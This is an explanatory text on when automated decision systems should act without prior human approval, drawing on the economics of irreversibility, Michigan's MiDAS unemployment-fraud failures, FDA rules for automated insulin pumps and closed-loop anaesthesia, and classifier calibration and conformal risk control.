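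| Frozen bank account | Access to the money | When a missed payment has cost the owner something the bank cannot return |
| Deleted file | The file, from a backup | When the system overwrites the backup |
| Report to the police | The record, by withdrawing the report | When officers act on it |

Reversibility differs from severity. Sending an e-mail to the wrong colleague is irreversible but usually harmless, while freezing a buyer's savings on the day of a house purchase can do serious damage even if the bank releases the money the next morning. Compensation differs from reversal because it gives a person something of similar value but leaves the loss in place. A right of appeal only lets someone ask for a reversal. To get one in time, they must know about the decision, be able to manage the procedure and receive an answer before the damage spreads.

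### The value of waiting

Irreversible choices call for extra caution because waiting has a value of its own when information may arrive while the choice is still open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and the development is permanent. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

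Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in a year, when it will know whether the dam is worthwhile. There is a 70% chance that the dam is worth 100 more than the untouched valley, and a 30% chance that it is worth 150 less. Building now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25, so it is better than never building. If the government waits, it builds only in the good case. Even if starting late reduces the dam's value by 10, waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

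If the government could remove the dam after a year and fully restore the valley at a cost of 10, building at once would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67, slightly more than waiting.

For classifiers, the same reasoning gives an argument for letting them take reversible actions without prior approval:

1. A mistake costs little if someone corrects it soon.
2. Evidence of the mistake will appear after the action.
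3. Somebody will see that evidence and undo the action in time.
4. Holding every case for a reviewer also does some harm.

If all four premises hold, acting first and correcting the mistakes can cost less than reviewing every case beforehand. In the cost rule, this means splitting F into two parts:

F = q × U + (1 − q) × L

The expected harm from a wrong action is F = qU + (1 − q)L, where q is the probability that someone undoes the action in time, U is the harm it still does if they do, and L is the harm if they don't. Suppose a wrongly frozen account costs its owner $50 if the bank lifts the freeze within a day and $5,000 otherwise. If the bank lifts 99% of wrongful freezes within a day, F is about $100. If it lifts only half of them in that time, F is about $2,500, even though lifting a freeze is just as easy in both cases.

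### Testing the premises

Small costs add up. If a bank wrongly freezes 100,000 accounts for a day at $50 each, its customers lose $5 million, and few banks would let a program make a single decision of that size without human review. One faulty rule can cause the same mistake in every case it applies to. Staff then have to correct all the mistakes at once, so q falls when the bank needs it to be high.

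Waiting does not always reveal a mistake, although Arrow and Fisher's planner learns more by waiting. A wrong action may leave no trace, or may even mislead people. Hulleman and colleagues noted that doctors take a defibrillator's shock as a sign that the patient needed one. The owner of a wrongly deleted file may not look for it until the last backup is gone.

Waiting does not always keep the choice open. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it next year, but when a patient is in ventricular fibrillation, a delay is as irreversible as a shock. A bank faces the same problem when it decides whether to hold a suspicious transfer for review or let it through to an account that a thief may empty within minutes.

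A mistake can be undone only if someone knows about it and has the means to act. In Michigan, tens of thousands of people had a legal right to challenge a computer's decision, and most never used it.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began handling the state's unemployment claims in October 2013. Until August 2015 it also decided, often without human involvement, whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the procedure in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between employers' wage records and a claimant's eligibility, it automatically sent a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did people who chose certain multiple-choice answers,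 even if they indicated that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest overpayment.

The questionnaire did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud. The agency let MiDAS make the decisions, although a consulting firm had suggested that the system only recommend them and that an examiner review each one. Under that proposal, an examiner who disagreed with MiDAS would have needed a manager's approval.

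Many of the accused did not know they had been accused. Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that MiDAS was applied to cases from as far back as 2007, so people could be accused long after they had stopped drawing benefits. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Jason Doss told the news site Bridge Michigan that he learned of his penalty from a reduced paycheck.

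A fraud finding meant repaying the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, a plaintiff in the federal case, faced a $28,380 penalty on $7,095 of benefits. People had 30 days to protest. After that, MiDAS issued demands for payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from people's wages.

On paper, the accused had ample time to challenge a finding before they lost money. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), they could ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. For the four people in that case, months or years passed between the finding and the first loss of money.

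Few people appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review, reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 49,910 people accused of fraud. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and the agency re-examined another 62,784 that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
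| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The news service MIRS reported 43,928 reversed fraud findings in *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Even if all 4,955 appeals had corrected wrong findings, they would have caught only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

About 15% of the findings the computer made alone were correct. The 93% error rate that many accounts quote comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the state cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Findings that involved an investigator were correct more often, but the two sets of cases may have differed, and staff could apply the same rules as the computer.

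In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so the penalty was wrong. In others, an employer had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned them during the weeks on benefits.

### Who knew, and who could stop it

Signs of trouble appeared more than a year before the unemployment agency switched off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In April 2014 an administrative law judge blamed one fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology. *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016) summarizes an audit that found judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals. The backlog of all appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015.

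A later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan helps explain the delay. The manager responsible for collecting overpayments testified that she lacked the power to stop it. When people phoned her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. An agency lawyer said he had recommended against the fraud rules, while the director said she was unaware of any problems with the system.

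Grant Bauserman challenged the finding against him on time, but the agency still took his tax refund six months after accusing him. It declared the finding void in September 2015 and returned his money. The agency had already collected $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk when it reconsidered her case in 2016, and its letter to her came back undeliverable. She had not kept her address current, and she later admitted the fraud MiDAS had accused her of in a court-approved agreement.

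In August 2017 the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (Associated Press, 2017). But the refunds came too late for many. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and people who still failed credit checks years later.

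The lawsuits went on until 2024. In one federal case, the agency agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings. In another, the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier decision had clearly established that notices and appeals like Michigan's were inadequate. The court did not decide whether Michigan's were adequate. Four claimants then settled for $180,000 with the contractors who had worked on MiDAS, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

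Bauserman and Broe sued the state agency in 2015. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court limited their case in 2019 to people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015, which excluded many of the accused. In 2022 the court held 4–3 that the plaintiffs could seek damages even though the state had already returned the two men's money.

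The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. Of those who filed, 969 (30%) were due an extra payment, averaging $4,131, for hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction. The share of all the accused who suffered such hardships may be lower, since those who suffered most had more reason to file, but hundreds of people still suffered lasting harm.

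### A scale of reversibility

Michigan could cancel a finding and refund the money, but it could not return the houses that some people had lost to foreclosure. A useful scale therefore rates an action by how far its effects on the person can still be undone when someone is likely to discover a mistake.

| Level | What happens to a mistake | Example | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It ends by itself before doing much harm | A card freeze that expires after an hour | After-the-fact review of a sample |
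| 2 | The operator finds and undoes it without a complaint | A deletion that staff check while a backup exists | After-the-fact review of every case before the deadline |
| 3 | The operator undoes it only if the affected person complains | A fraud finding before collection starts | Prior approval, or a veto window that starts when the person confirms receiving the notice |
| 4 | Only compensation is possible | A home lost after a wrongful seizure of wages | Prior approval |
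| 5 | Nothing can make up for it | A death | Prior approval, unless waiting risks an equally grave loss |

The exception at level 5 covers the defibrillator. It can also apply at level 4 if a delay would cause someone else to lose their home or life savings.

To place an action on the scale, a designer can collect known mistakes and measure how long each took to discover, what share were undone and how much harm had occurred by then. Those measurements also give estimates of q, U and L. The sample should include people who have moved, are ill or don't read official mail, because an average can hide the fact that an appeal is useless to some people. If the classifier acts thousands of times a day, the designer should also estimate how many mistakes one faulty rule could cause before anyone noticed.

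Most actions move down the scale as time passes, but an operator can slow this. In its guidance, the U.S. Department of Labor tells states to make reasonable attempts to notify people, including by phone or e-mail, and to document those attempts. It adds that extra steps may be necessary when someone's benefit year has already ended, as it had for several people MiDAS accused. If Michigan had delayed collection until an employee reached the claimant, many wrong findings would have stayed at level 3 while the agency corrected them.

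Two identical actions with the same deadline for reversal can differ in how reversible they are, depending on how soon someone notices the mistake. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, a wrongly deleted file that somebody opens every morning is easy to recover, but a tax record that its owner needs once a year will probably be unrecoverable by the time anyone misses it.

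## Limits on the action: automated insulin and anaesthesia

Insulin pumps in the United States now raise and lower insulin delivery every five minutes, all night, without human approval, even though the risks seem to call for it. Nobody can remove insulin once a pump has delivered it under the skin. A wearer who notices an overdose can eat sugar, but one who is asleep may have a seizure before anyone finds out.

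The FDA allowed automated insulin delivery in stages, by limiting what a pump could do when its software was wrong. A limit can apply to an action's size, direction (more insulin or less) or duration. It lowers F, the harm of a wrong action in the cost rule, without making the classifier more accurate. But a limited action also helps less when the classifier is right.

### Why pumps could withhold insulin before they could add it

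People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. A pump gives them a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, which they order for meals or to bring down a high reading. A sensor under the skin estimates their glucose about every five minutes. The usual goal is to keep it between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for one pump lists the harms of delivering too much or too little insulin. Too much causes low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, coma and, rarely, death. Too little causes high blood sugar and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can also be fatal. An overdose of fast-acting insulin can make blood sugar dangerously low within an hour or two, but ketoacidosis usually takes several hours to develop after a pump stops, which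 leaves time for the pump to restart or for the wearer to notice.

A hypothetical pump wearer gets 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. If the pump wrongly stops for two hours, it withholds 2 units, and a glucose level that would have been 120 ends up at about 220. The wearer can correct that with 2 units. If the pump wrongly adds 2 units, an error of the same size, their glucose falls from 120 towards 20, which can be fatal.

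### From stopping insulin to dosing it

| First US authorisation | What the pump may do on its own | Device |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Stop insulin at a low reading | MiniMed 530G |
| 2016 | Stop insulin when it predicts a low | MiniMed 670G |
| 2016 | Raise and lower background insulin | MiniMed 670G |
| 2019 | Give correction doses | Control-IQ |
| 2023 | Set almost all doses, starting from body weight | iLet |

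Medtronic (2013) announced the MiniMed 530G as the first US system that could stop insulin automatically. When the sensor reading fell to a preset level, the pump sounded an alarm, and it stopped delivery if the wearer did not respond. This gave the wearer a veto window, as the wearable defibrillator does. The pump resumed delivery automatically after two hours.

The Medtronic-funded ASPIRE In-Home trial tested this feature, and Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had already had low blood sugar at night. Of these, 121 got a pump that could suspend insulin, and 126 got a pump and sensor without that feature. Over three months, people with the suspending pump had 1.5 night-time lows a week, against 2.2 in the comparison group. A combined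 measure of the lows' depth and duration was also 37.5% smaller with the suspending pump.

The trial also tested whether withholding insulin would push glucose too high. Average glucose over the three months, measured by a blood test called HbA1c, changed about equally in both groups, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. The pump stayed off for the full two hours on 1,438 occasions at night, and the average sensor reading was about 93 mg/dL, well within the normal range. Four people had a severe low, all in the comparison group, but that is too few to show that the pump prevented such events.

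A pump that waits for a low reading before stopping insulin acts late, because the insulin already under the skin keeps working. The 670G could therefore stop delivery when it predicted a low, and so could Tandem's Basal-IQ, which the FDA approved in June 2018. Every five minutes, Basal-IQ checks whether glucose is below 70 mg/dL or likely to fall below 80 within half an hour. If so, it stops insulin until glucose begins to rise. According to the FDA, it also restarts delivery after 120 minutes of suspension within any 150-minute window.

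That limit guarantees only 30 minutes of insulin delivery in every 150, so a sensor stuck on a false low could still deprive the wearer of up to four-fifths of their background insulin for as long as the error lasted. Ketoacidosis results from the total insulin missed, which a cap on each suspension does not limit.

### Correction doses

With Control-IQ, the FDA let software add a whole dose. Business Wire (2020) carried Tandem's announcement that it was the first system cleared to deliver automatic correction boluses. The software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, and diaTribe's *Tandem's Control-IQ Cleared in United States* gives the thresholds:

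| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the wearer's own settings |
| 160 to 180 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Also gives a correction dose |

By day, the pump gives at most one correction an hour, and each is about 60% of the dose that would bring glucose down to 110. Suppose the hypothetical wearer's glucose is steady at 120, but a faulty sensor leads the software to predict 220. A full correction would be 2.2 units, enough to lower glucose from 120 to 10. At 60%, the dose is 1.3 units, which lowers it to about 54. The wearer would need sugar promptly, but most people recover from a low like this. The pump would also stop background insulin as glucose fell, if the sensor was working again by then.

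This limit does not protect against a larger error. If the software predicted 300, even the reduced dose would be about 2.3 units, more than enough to be fatal. Because the limit is a percentage, the dose it allows grows with the error, so its protection depends on the sensor being roughly right. The FDA therefore sets separate accuracy rules for the sensors.

The iLet, which the FDA cleared in May 2023, automates more of the dosing. The user enters a body weight, and the software sets and adjusts the doses. Instead of counting carbohydrates, the user announces whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) compared the device with usual care in 219 people aged 6 to 79. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Episodes of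 severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care. Chance could easily explain that difference, but a 13-week trial could also miss a real increase.

Automated insulin systems still leave meals partly to the user. Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it, so software that waits for the sensor to register a meal gives insulin too late to match the rise. In the version of Medtronic's software that the FDA cleared in February 2026, the user remains responsible for meal doses, according to the clearance documents republished by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy.

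### What the Control-IQ trial found

The FDA's memo on Control-IQ, republished by Innolitics, describes the main trial, which lasted six months. Seven US clinics randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and a sensor with no automatic dosing. The 168 participants were aged 14 to 71.

| | Control-IQ | Pump and sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL, before | 61% | 59% |
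| Time at 70–180 mg/dL, during | 71% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, before | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, during | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| HbA1c, before | 7.40% | 7.40% |
| HbA1c, during | 7.06% | 7.39% |

People using Control-IQ spent about two and a half more hours a day in the target glucose range. They also spent less time with low blood glucose, even though the software could now add insulin. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood glucose. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, which dosing software cannot correct.

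The investigators had to pause the trial twice because of software faults. One caused the pump to suspend background insulin and give correction doses when it should not have. Several people received too much insulin, though none reported harm. The other fault, triggered by an incomplete bolus request, wrongly suspended insulin in about 45 people, one of whom developed raised ketones, an early sign of ketoacidosis. Tandem fixed both with updates. Such a fault can affect every pump that runs the same software, much as one faulty rule in Michigan's fraud system affected thousands of claimants.

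High blood sugar with ketones, or similar events serious enough to report, occurred 13 times with Control-IQ and twice in the smaller comparison group. The FDA thought the gap might come from differences in what people reported, since home ketone meters recorded similar numbers of raised readings in both groups. It also noted that the participants were unusually well educated and that the trial was too small to compare rates of rare harms. It therefore ordered a one-year follow-up study of at least 1,354 people.

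The same memo includes a small test of whether people improve on the software's calculations. Control-IQ's dose calculator fills in the sensor reading when a wearer orders a bolus, and the wearer can accept or change the suggested dose. When glucose started below 250 mg/dL, low readings were about equally common after accepted and changed doses. When it started higher, a run of at least five low readings followed 13% of the accepted doses and 9% of the changed ones. This is weak evidence because wearers chose which doses to change, but it suggests that their judgment helped only when the doses were large.

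### The FDA's rules for closed-loop devices

The FDA drew general lessons from devices like these in its 2023 guidance, which also covers anaesthesia machines. The FDA recommends the development procedures in IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop medical controllers, and will probably ask a company that departs from the guidance to explain why.

Entrance criteria specify the information a device must have before automatic treatment begins. Control-IQ requires the wearer's weight and total daily insulin, and it sets minimums of 55 pounds and 10 units because its maker judged that it might be unsafe below those values. Exit criteria cover the information the device must give the person taking over when automatic treatment ends. The FDA wants that information to include the state of both the patient and the device, since someone who doesn't know how much drug is already in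 the body cannot choose the next dose safely.

Besides a maximum dose, manufacturers are advised to consider a cap on the total drug given over time, counting any the body has not yet responded to. Basal-IQ's 120-minute rule, which limits how long insulin can be suspended, sets no such cap. Manufacturers should also consider limits on how fast a dose may change and how far the patient's measurements may overshoot the target. Some limits are absolute. For example, a machine that mixes anaesthetic gases should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air.

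Disturbance analysis means listing whatever could disrupt the control loop and testing the device against it. The list includes meals, exercise and illness for insulin, and other drugs, changes in the patient's position and electrical noise from surgical instruments in an operating theatre. The FDA wants companies to test the worst foreseeable cases, including a sensor that drops out and a pump that fails. Companies following the IEC standard also specify how quickly the controlled measurement should settle and how far it may stray from the target.

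A sensor that is good enough for displaying readings may not be good enough for controlling doses automatically. A rule that worked in a clinical study may fail if software applies it more often. The FDA's example is a study in which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour. If a machine applies the same rule every few minutes, it may give more of the drug before the last change has taken effect.

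Automatic treatment can also hide that a patient is getting worse. If a patient is bleeding and a machine keeps raising the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure, the pressure stays normal and the usual alarm doesn't sound. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much drug it is giving and warn users when the dose has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected.

The guidance names four hazards that come from how people use automation:

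| Hazard | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | People check the device less often because they expect it to work | A parent stops looking at a child's readings at night |
| Automation bias | People believe the device without verifying it | A wearer who feels shaky trusts a high reading and skips a finger-prick test |
| Loss of situational awareness | People lose track of the patient or the device | A nurse takes over without knowing the last hour's doses |
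| Skill degradation | People forget how to do the task themselves | A wearer can no longer work out a dose when the pump breaks |

All four hazards make a human backup less useful, and they tend to grow as the device becomes more reliable. If a company relies on the user to step in, the FDA wants test results showing that users do so. It also suggests simulating these failures in training, so that trainees learn what it is like to miss one.

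### The legal conditions for insulin controllers

Insulin software has its own binding rules, which the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out as section 862.1356 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to software that calculates a drug dose from glucose and other measurements and directs a connected pump to deliver it. The rules date from December 2019, when the agency authorised Control-IQ.

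The FDA placed this software in class II, its middle category of risk, subject to "special controls". A manufacturer must:

- provide clinical data from the people who will use the device, and a study showing that they can use it safely;
- show that treatment stays safe when the software loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns;
- trace every identified hazard to a control, and test that control in the final design;
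- accept readings only from glucose sensors, and send orders only to pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency agrees to an exception;
- store a record of every command, confirmation, malfunction, alarm and lost connection;
- agree with the makers of the sensor and pump who will investigate complaints and report harm;
- train users and clinicians, and state in the labelling how often severe lows and ketoacidosis occurred in the study.

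The labelling must also warn against use in children unless there is evidence that the device is safe for them. Control-IQ was initially for people aged 14 and over. In June 2020 the FDA extended it to ages 6 to 13 and, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* (2020), added that group to the required follow-up study.

Section 862.1356 sets no maximum dose, glucose target or limit on how long a pump may suspend insulin. Each manufacturer chooses those numbers and supports them with evidence. This makes the rule flexible, but it also allows the limits to loosen without any change in the law. The manufacturer of a later device of the same type usually needs only to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Basal-IQ, which could only withhold insulin, had to go through the FDA's stricter premarket approval.

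The limits have loosened. When the FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 pump in January 2022, its lowest glucose target was 110 mg/dL. In December 2025 the agency accepted a target of 100, based on a trial in simulated patients. The same clearance changed an alert so that users can stay in automatic mode after acknowledging it (reproduced in Innolitics, 2025). A lower target leaves less room for error before glucose becomes too low. Simulation can test thousands of foreseeable situations cheaply, but it can reveal only failures that the model includes.

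### What the Omnipod 5 does without a sensor

The Omnipod 5 normally recalculates insulin every five minutes. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it enters a state called "Automated: Limited". The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* specifies that the wearer then gets no more than the background insulin already programmed into the pump. The same limit applies while a new sensor warms up. Once the pump receives a valid reading, it returns to full automatic control by itself.

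The limit guards against both too much insulin and too little. If the pump kept delivering a dose it had raised just before the sensor failed, it could cause a severe glucose low that the sensor wouldn't detect. If the pump stopped altogether and the sensor stayed off all night, the wearer could develop ketoacidosis. The pump instead falls back on the programmed dose, which a doctor or the wearer chose in advance for times without automatic control. That dose may still be wrong for someone who has just exercised or skipped a meal, but the wearer can measure their glucose by hand.

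The best fallback when a sensor fails depends on the drug. The FDA's guidance describes a machine that loses its sensor, continues giving the drug at a fixed, predetermined level and alerts the user. That makes sense during an operation, when stopping an anaesthetic could wake the patient. For light sedation during a routine examination, stopping the drug is usually safer.

### Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine that delivered propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, made it for doctors and nurses who were not anaesthesia specialists. Propofol makes people drowsy within a minute or so, but too much can stop their breathing. No drug reverses it, though the effect usually fades within minutes once the infusion stops.

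The makers of Sedasys restricted it much as the first automated insulin pumps were restricted. It gave the first dose slowly, over about three minutes. It then tracked the patient's oxygen and breathing, and repeatedly prompted the patient by voice and vibration to squeeze a handset. If the patient stopped responding or their oxygen fell, Sedasys reduced or stopped the drug, but only a clinician could raise the dose.

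Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011), in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation for Upper Endoscopy and Colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 496 adults to the Sedasys machine and 504 to the usual combination of a sedative and an opioid. A measure of how far and for how long oxygen fell was 23.6 with Sedasys and 88.0 with usual care. Patients on Sedasys recovered faster, and 5.8% had an adverse event, compared with 8.7% of the others. The trial did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, which many clinics were adopting.

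An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval in 2009, but the agency refused in 2010. Propofol's labelling reserves the drug for people trained in general anaesthesia, and the dispute was largely about whether a machine could make up for the lack of that training. Ethicon appealed, and the FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013. Clinics could use it only in those two examinations, for minimal to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or had mild illness. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available to help.

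Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. The requirement to keep an anaesthesia professional close by probably contributed, because it reduced the money a clinic saved by leaving that person out of the room. Many doctors and patients also preferred deeper sedation than Sedasys could provide, and anaesthetists had opposed the machine from the start.

The cost rule helps explain why automation spread in diabetes care but failed in sedation. An insulin pump can adjust the dose at three in the morning, when the wearer is asleep and would otherwise get a fixed dose. During a colonoscopy, a doctor and a nurse are already beside the patient, so the delay for human review, D, is only a few seconds. Sedasys could save the cost of an expert, R, but the FDA's staffing condition meant that part of that cost remained. Although the machine performed well in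 its trial, letting it act without a specialist's approval offered little additional benefit.

### Closed-loop anaesthesia today

Closed-loop systems have done better where an anaesthetist stays in charge. In 2022 the FDA approved GE HealthCare's End-tidal Control, which makes repeated small adjustments to the flow of oxygen and anaesthetic gas to keep their concentrations in the patient's exhaled breath at levels chosen by the anaesthetist, who remains in the room.

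Research systems go further and control intravenous drugs using the bispectral index, a brain-activity score from 0 to 100. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. In *Closed-Loop Coadministration of Propofol and Remifentanil Guided by Bispectral Index*, Liu, Chazot and colleagues (2011) compared automatic with manual control in 167 patients. The score was between 40 and 60 for 82% of the time under automatic control and 71% under manual control.

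Later work found similar results. *Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia* (Pasin, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 randomized trials with a total of 1,284 patients. Compared with manual control, automatic systems used less propofol to put patients to sleep, kept them at the intended depth for longer and slightly shortened recovery. In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (2020), Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues randomly assigned 90 patients aged 60 or over to manual care or to automatic control of anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, the automated group scored about one point higher on a 30-point test of thinking and memory. One small trial cannot show whether that difference is real or lasts.

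These trials show that software holds a number steady better than a busy person does, but not that it could work alone. An anaesthetist was present throughout, ready to take over, so the trials tested the software and the anaesthetist together. The brain-activity score is only an indirect measure of consciousness, and electrical noise and muscle-relaxing drugs can distort it. If about half of the 1,284 patients had automatic control and none of them suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 1 in 200.

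## Confidence: when a score is good enough to act on

An insulin pump's dose limits protect the wearer only if the glucose reading is roughly right, and other automatic actions depend on their inputs in the same way. The cost rule requires p, the probability that an action is warranted. But many classifiers produce only a score, and a score of 90 out of 100 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.

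### Scores and probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the cases it scores at 90%, nine in ten should be correct. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, write the condition as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p from 0 to 1.

A calibrated score can still be useless. Suppose three programs estimate the chance that each of ten bank cards is stolen. Five of the cards are stolen, including four of the first five.

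| Program | Score for cards 1–5 (four stolen) | Score for cards 6–10 (one stolen) | Calibrated? | Separates the cards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| B | 80% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 99% | 90% | No | Yes |

Program A is calibrated but doesn't show the bank which cards to freeze. Program C ranks the cards as well as B does, but a bank that froze every card C scored above 85% would freeze all ten, five of them wrongly. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. C's gap is 19 points on half the cards and 70 points on the other half, so its error is 44.5 points, compared with zero for A and B.

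Ten cases are too few to show whether a program is calibrated. Given ten cases scored at 90%, even a perfectly calibrated program will get three or more wrong about 7% of the time.

Language models can behave like program C. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis, estimate its chance of solving each one and then try. Its estimates averaged 61.7% on the 87 valid problems, but it solved nine (10.3%). Yet a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time. This measure of ranking, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. A mathematician could use these estimates to choose which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the model will solve it.

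Besides scoring well, a reliable system has to keep its error rate low with the patients, equipment and faults found in real use, and switch to a safe fallback when an input is missing.

### Acting only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system acts only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = cases the system accepts / all cases

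selective risk = wrong decisions among accepted cases / accepted cases

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. A system that refers every case to a human reviewer makes no automated errors, but it also doesn't reduce the reviewers' work.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, measured this trade-off on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. They asked nine models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. They also recorded the token probability, which is the probability the model computed for the letter of its answer. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, their rates imply roughly these results per 1,000 questions:

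| Gate | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Selective risk | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 110 | 11% | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 616 | 29 | 5% | 384 |
| Token probability | 717 | 14 | 2% | 283 |

Filtering by token probability let through more answers but fewer mistakes. The researchers chose each threshold using the same questions they reported results on, so the results would probably be slightly worse on new questions. The model was also right on about two-thirds of the 283 questions that a person would have to check.

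### What conformal risk control guarantees

A threshold that kept errors below 5% on past cases may let through more than 5% on new ones. Conformal risk control adds a margin for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n cases whose right answers are known, a loss for each case that cannot exceed B, and a limit α on the average loss. They then choose the least cautious setting for which

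n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the n cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term treats the next case as if it were the worst possible. Suppose a clinic has 199 labelled cases and counts a loss of 1 whenever its program acts wrongly and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 5%, the formula becomes (wrong actions + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05. The clinic can therefore use the lowest threshold that would have produced at most nine wrong actions.

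The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. It assumes that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, and that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, the cases should all come from the same unchanging source. If the clinic buys a new scanner or starts seeing healthier patients, the guarantee may no longer hold.

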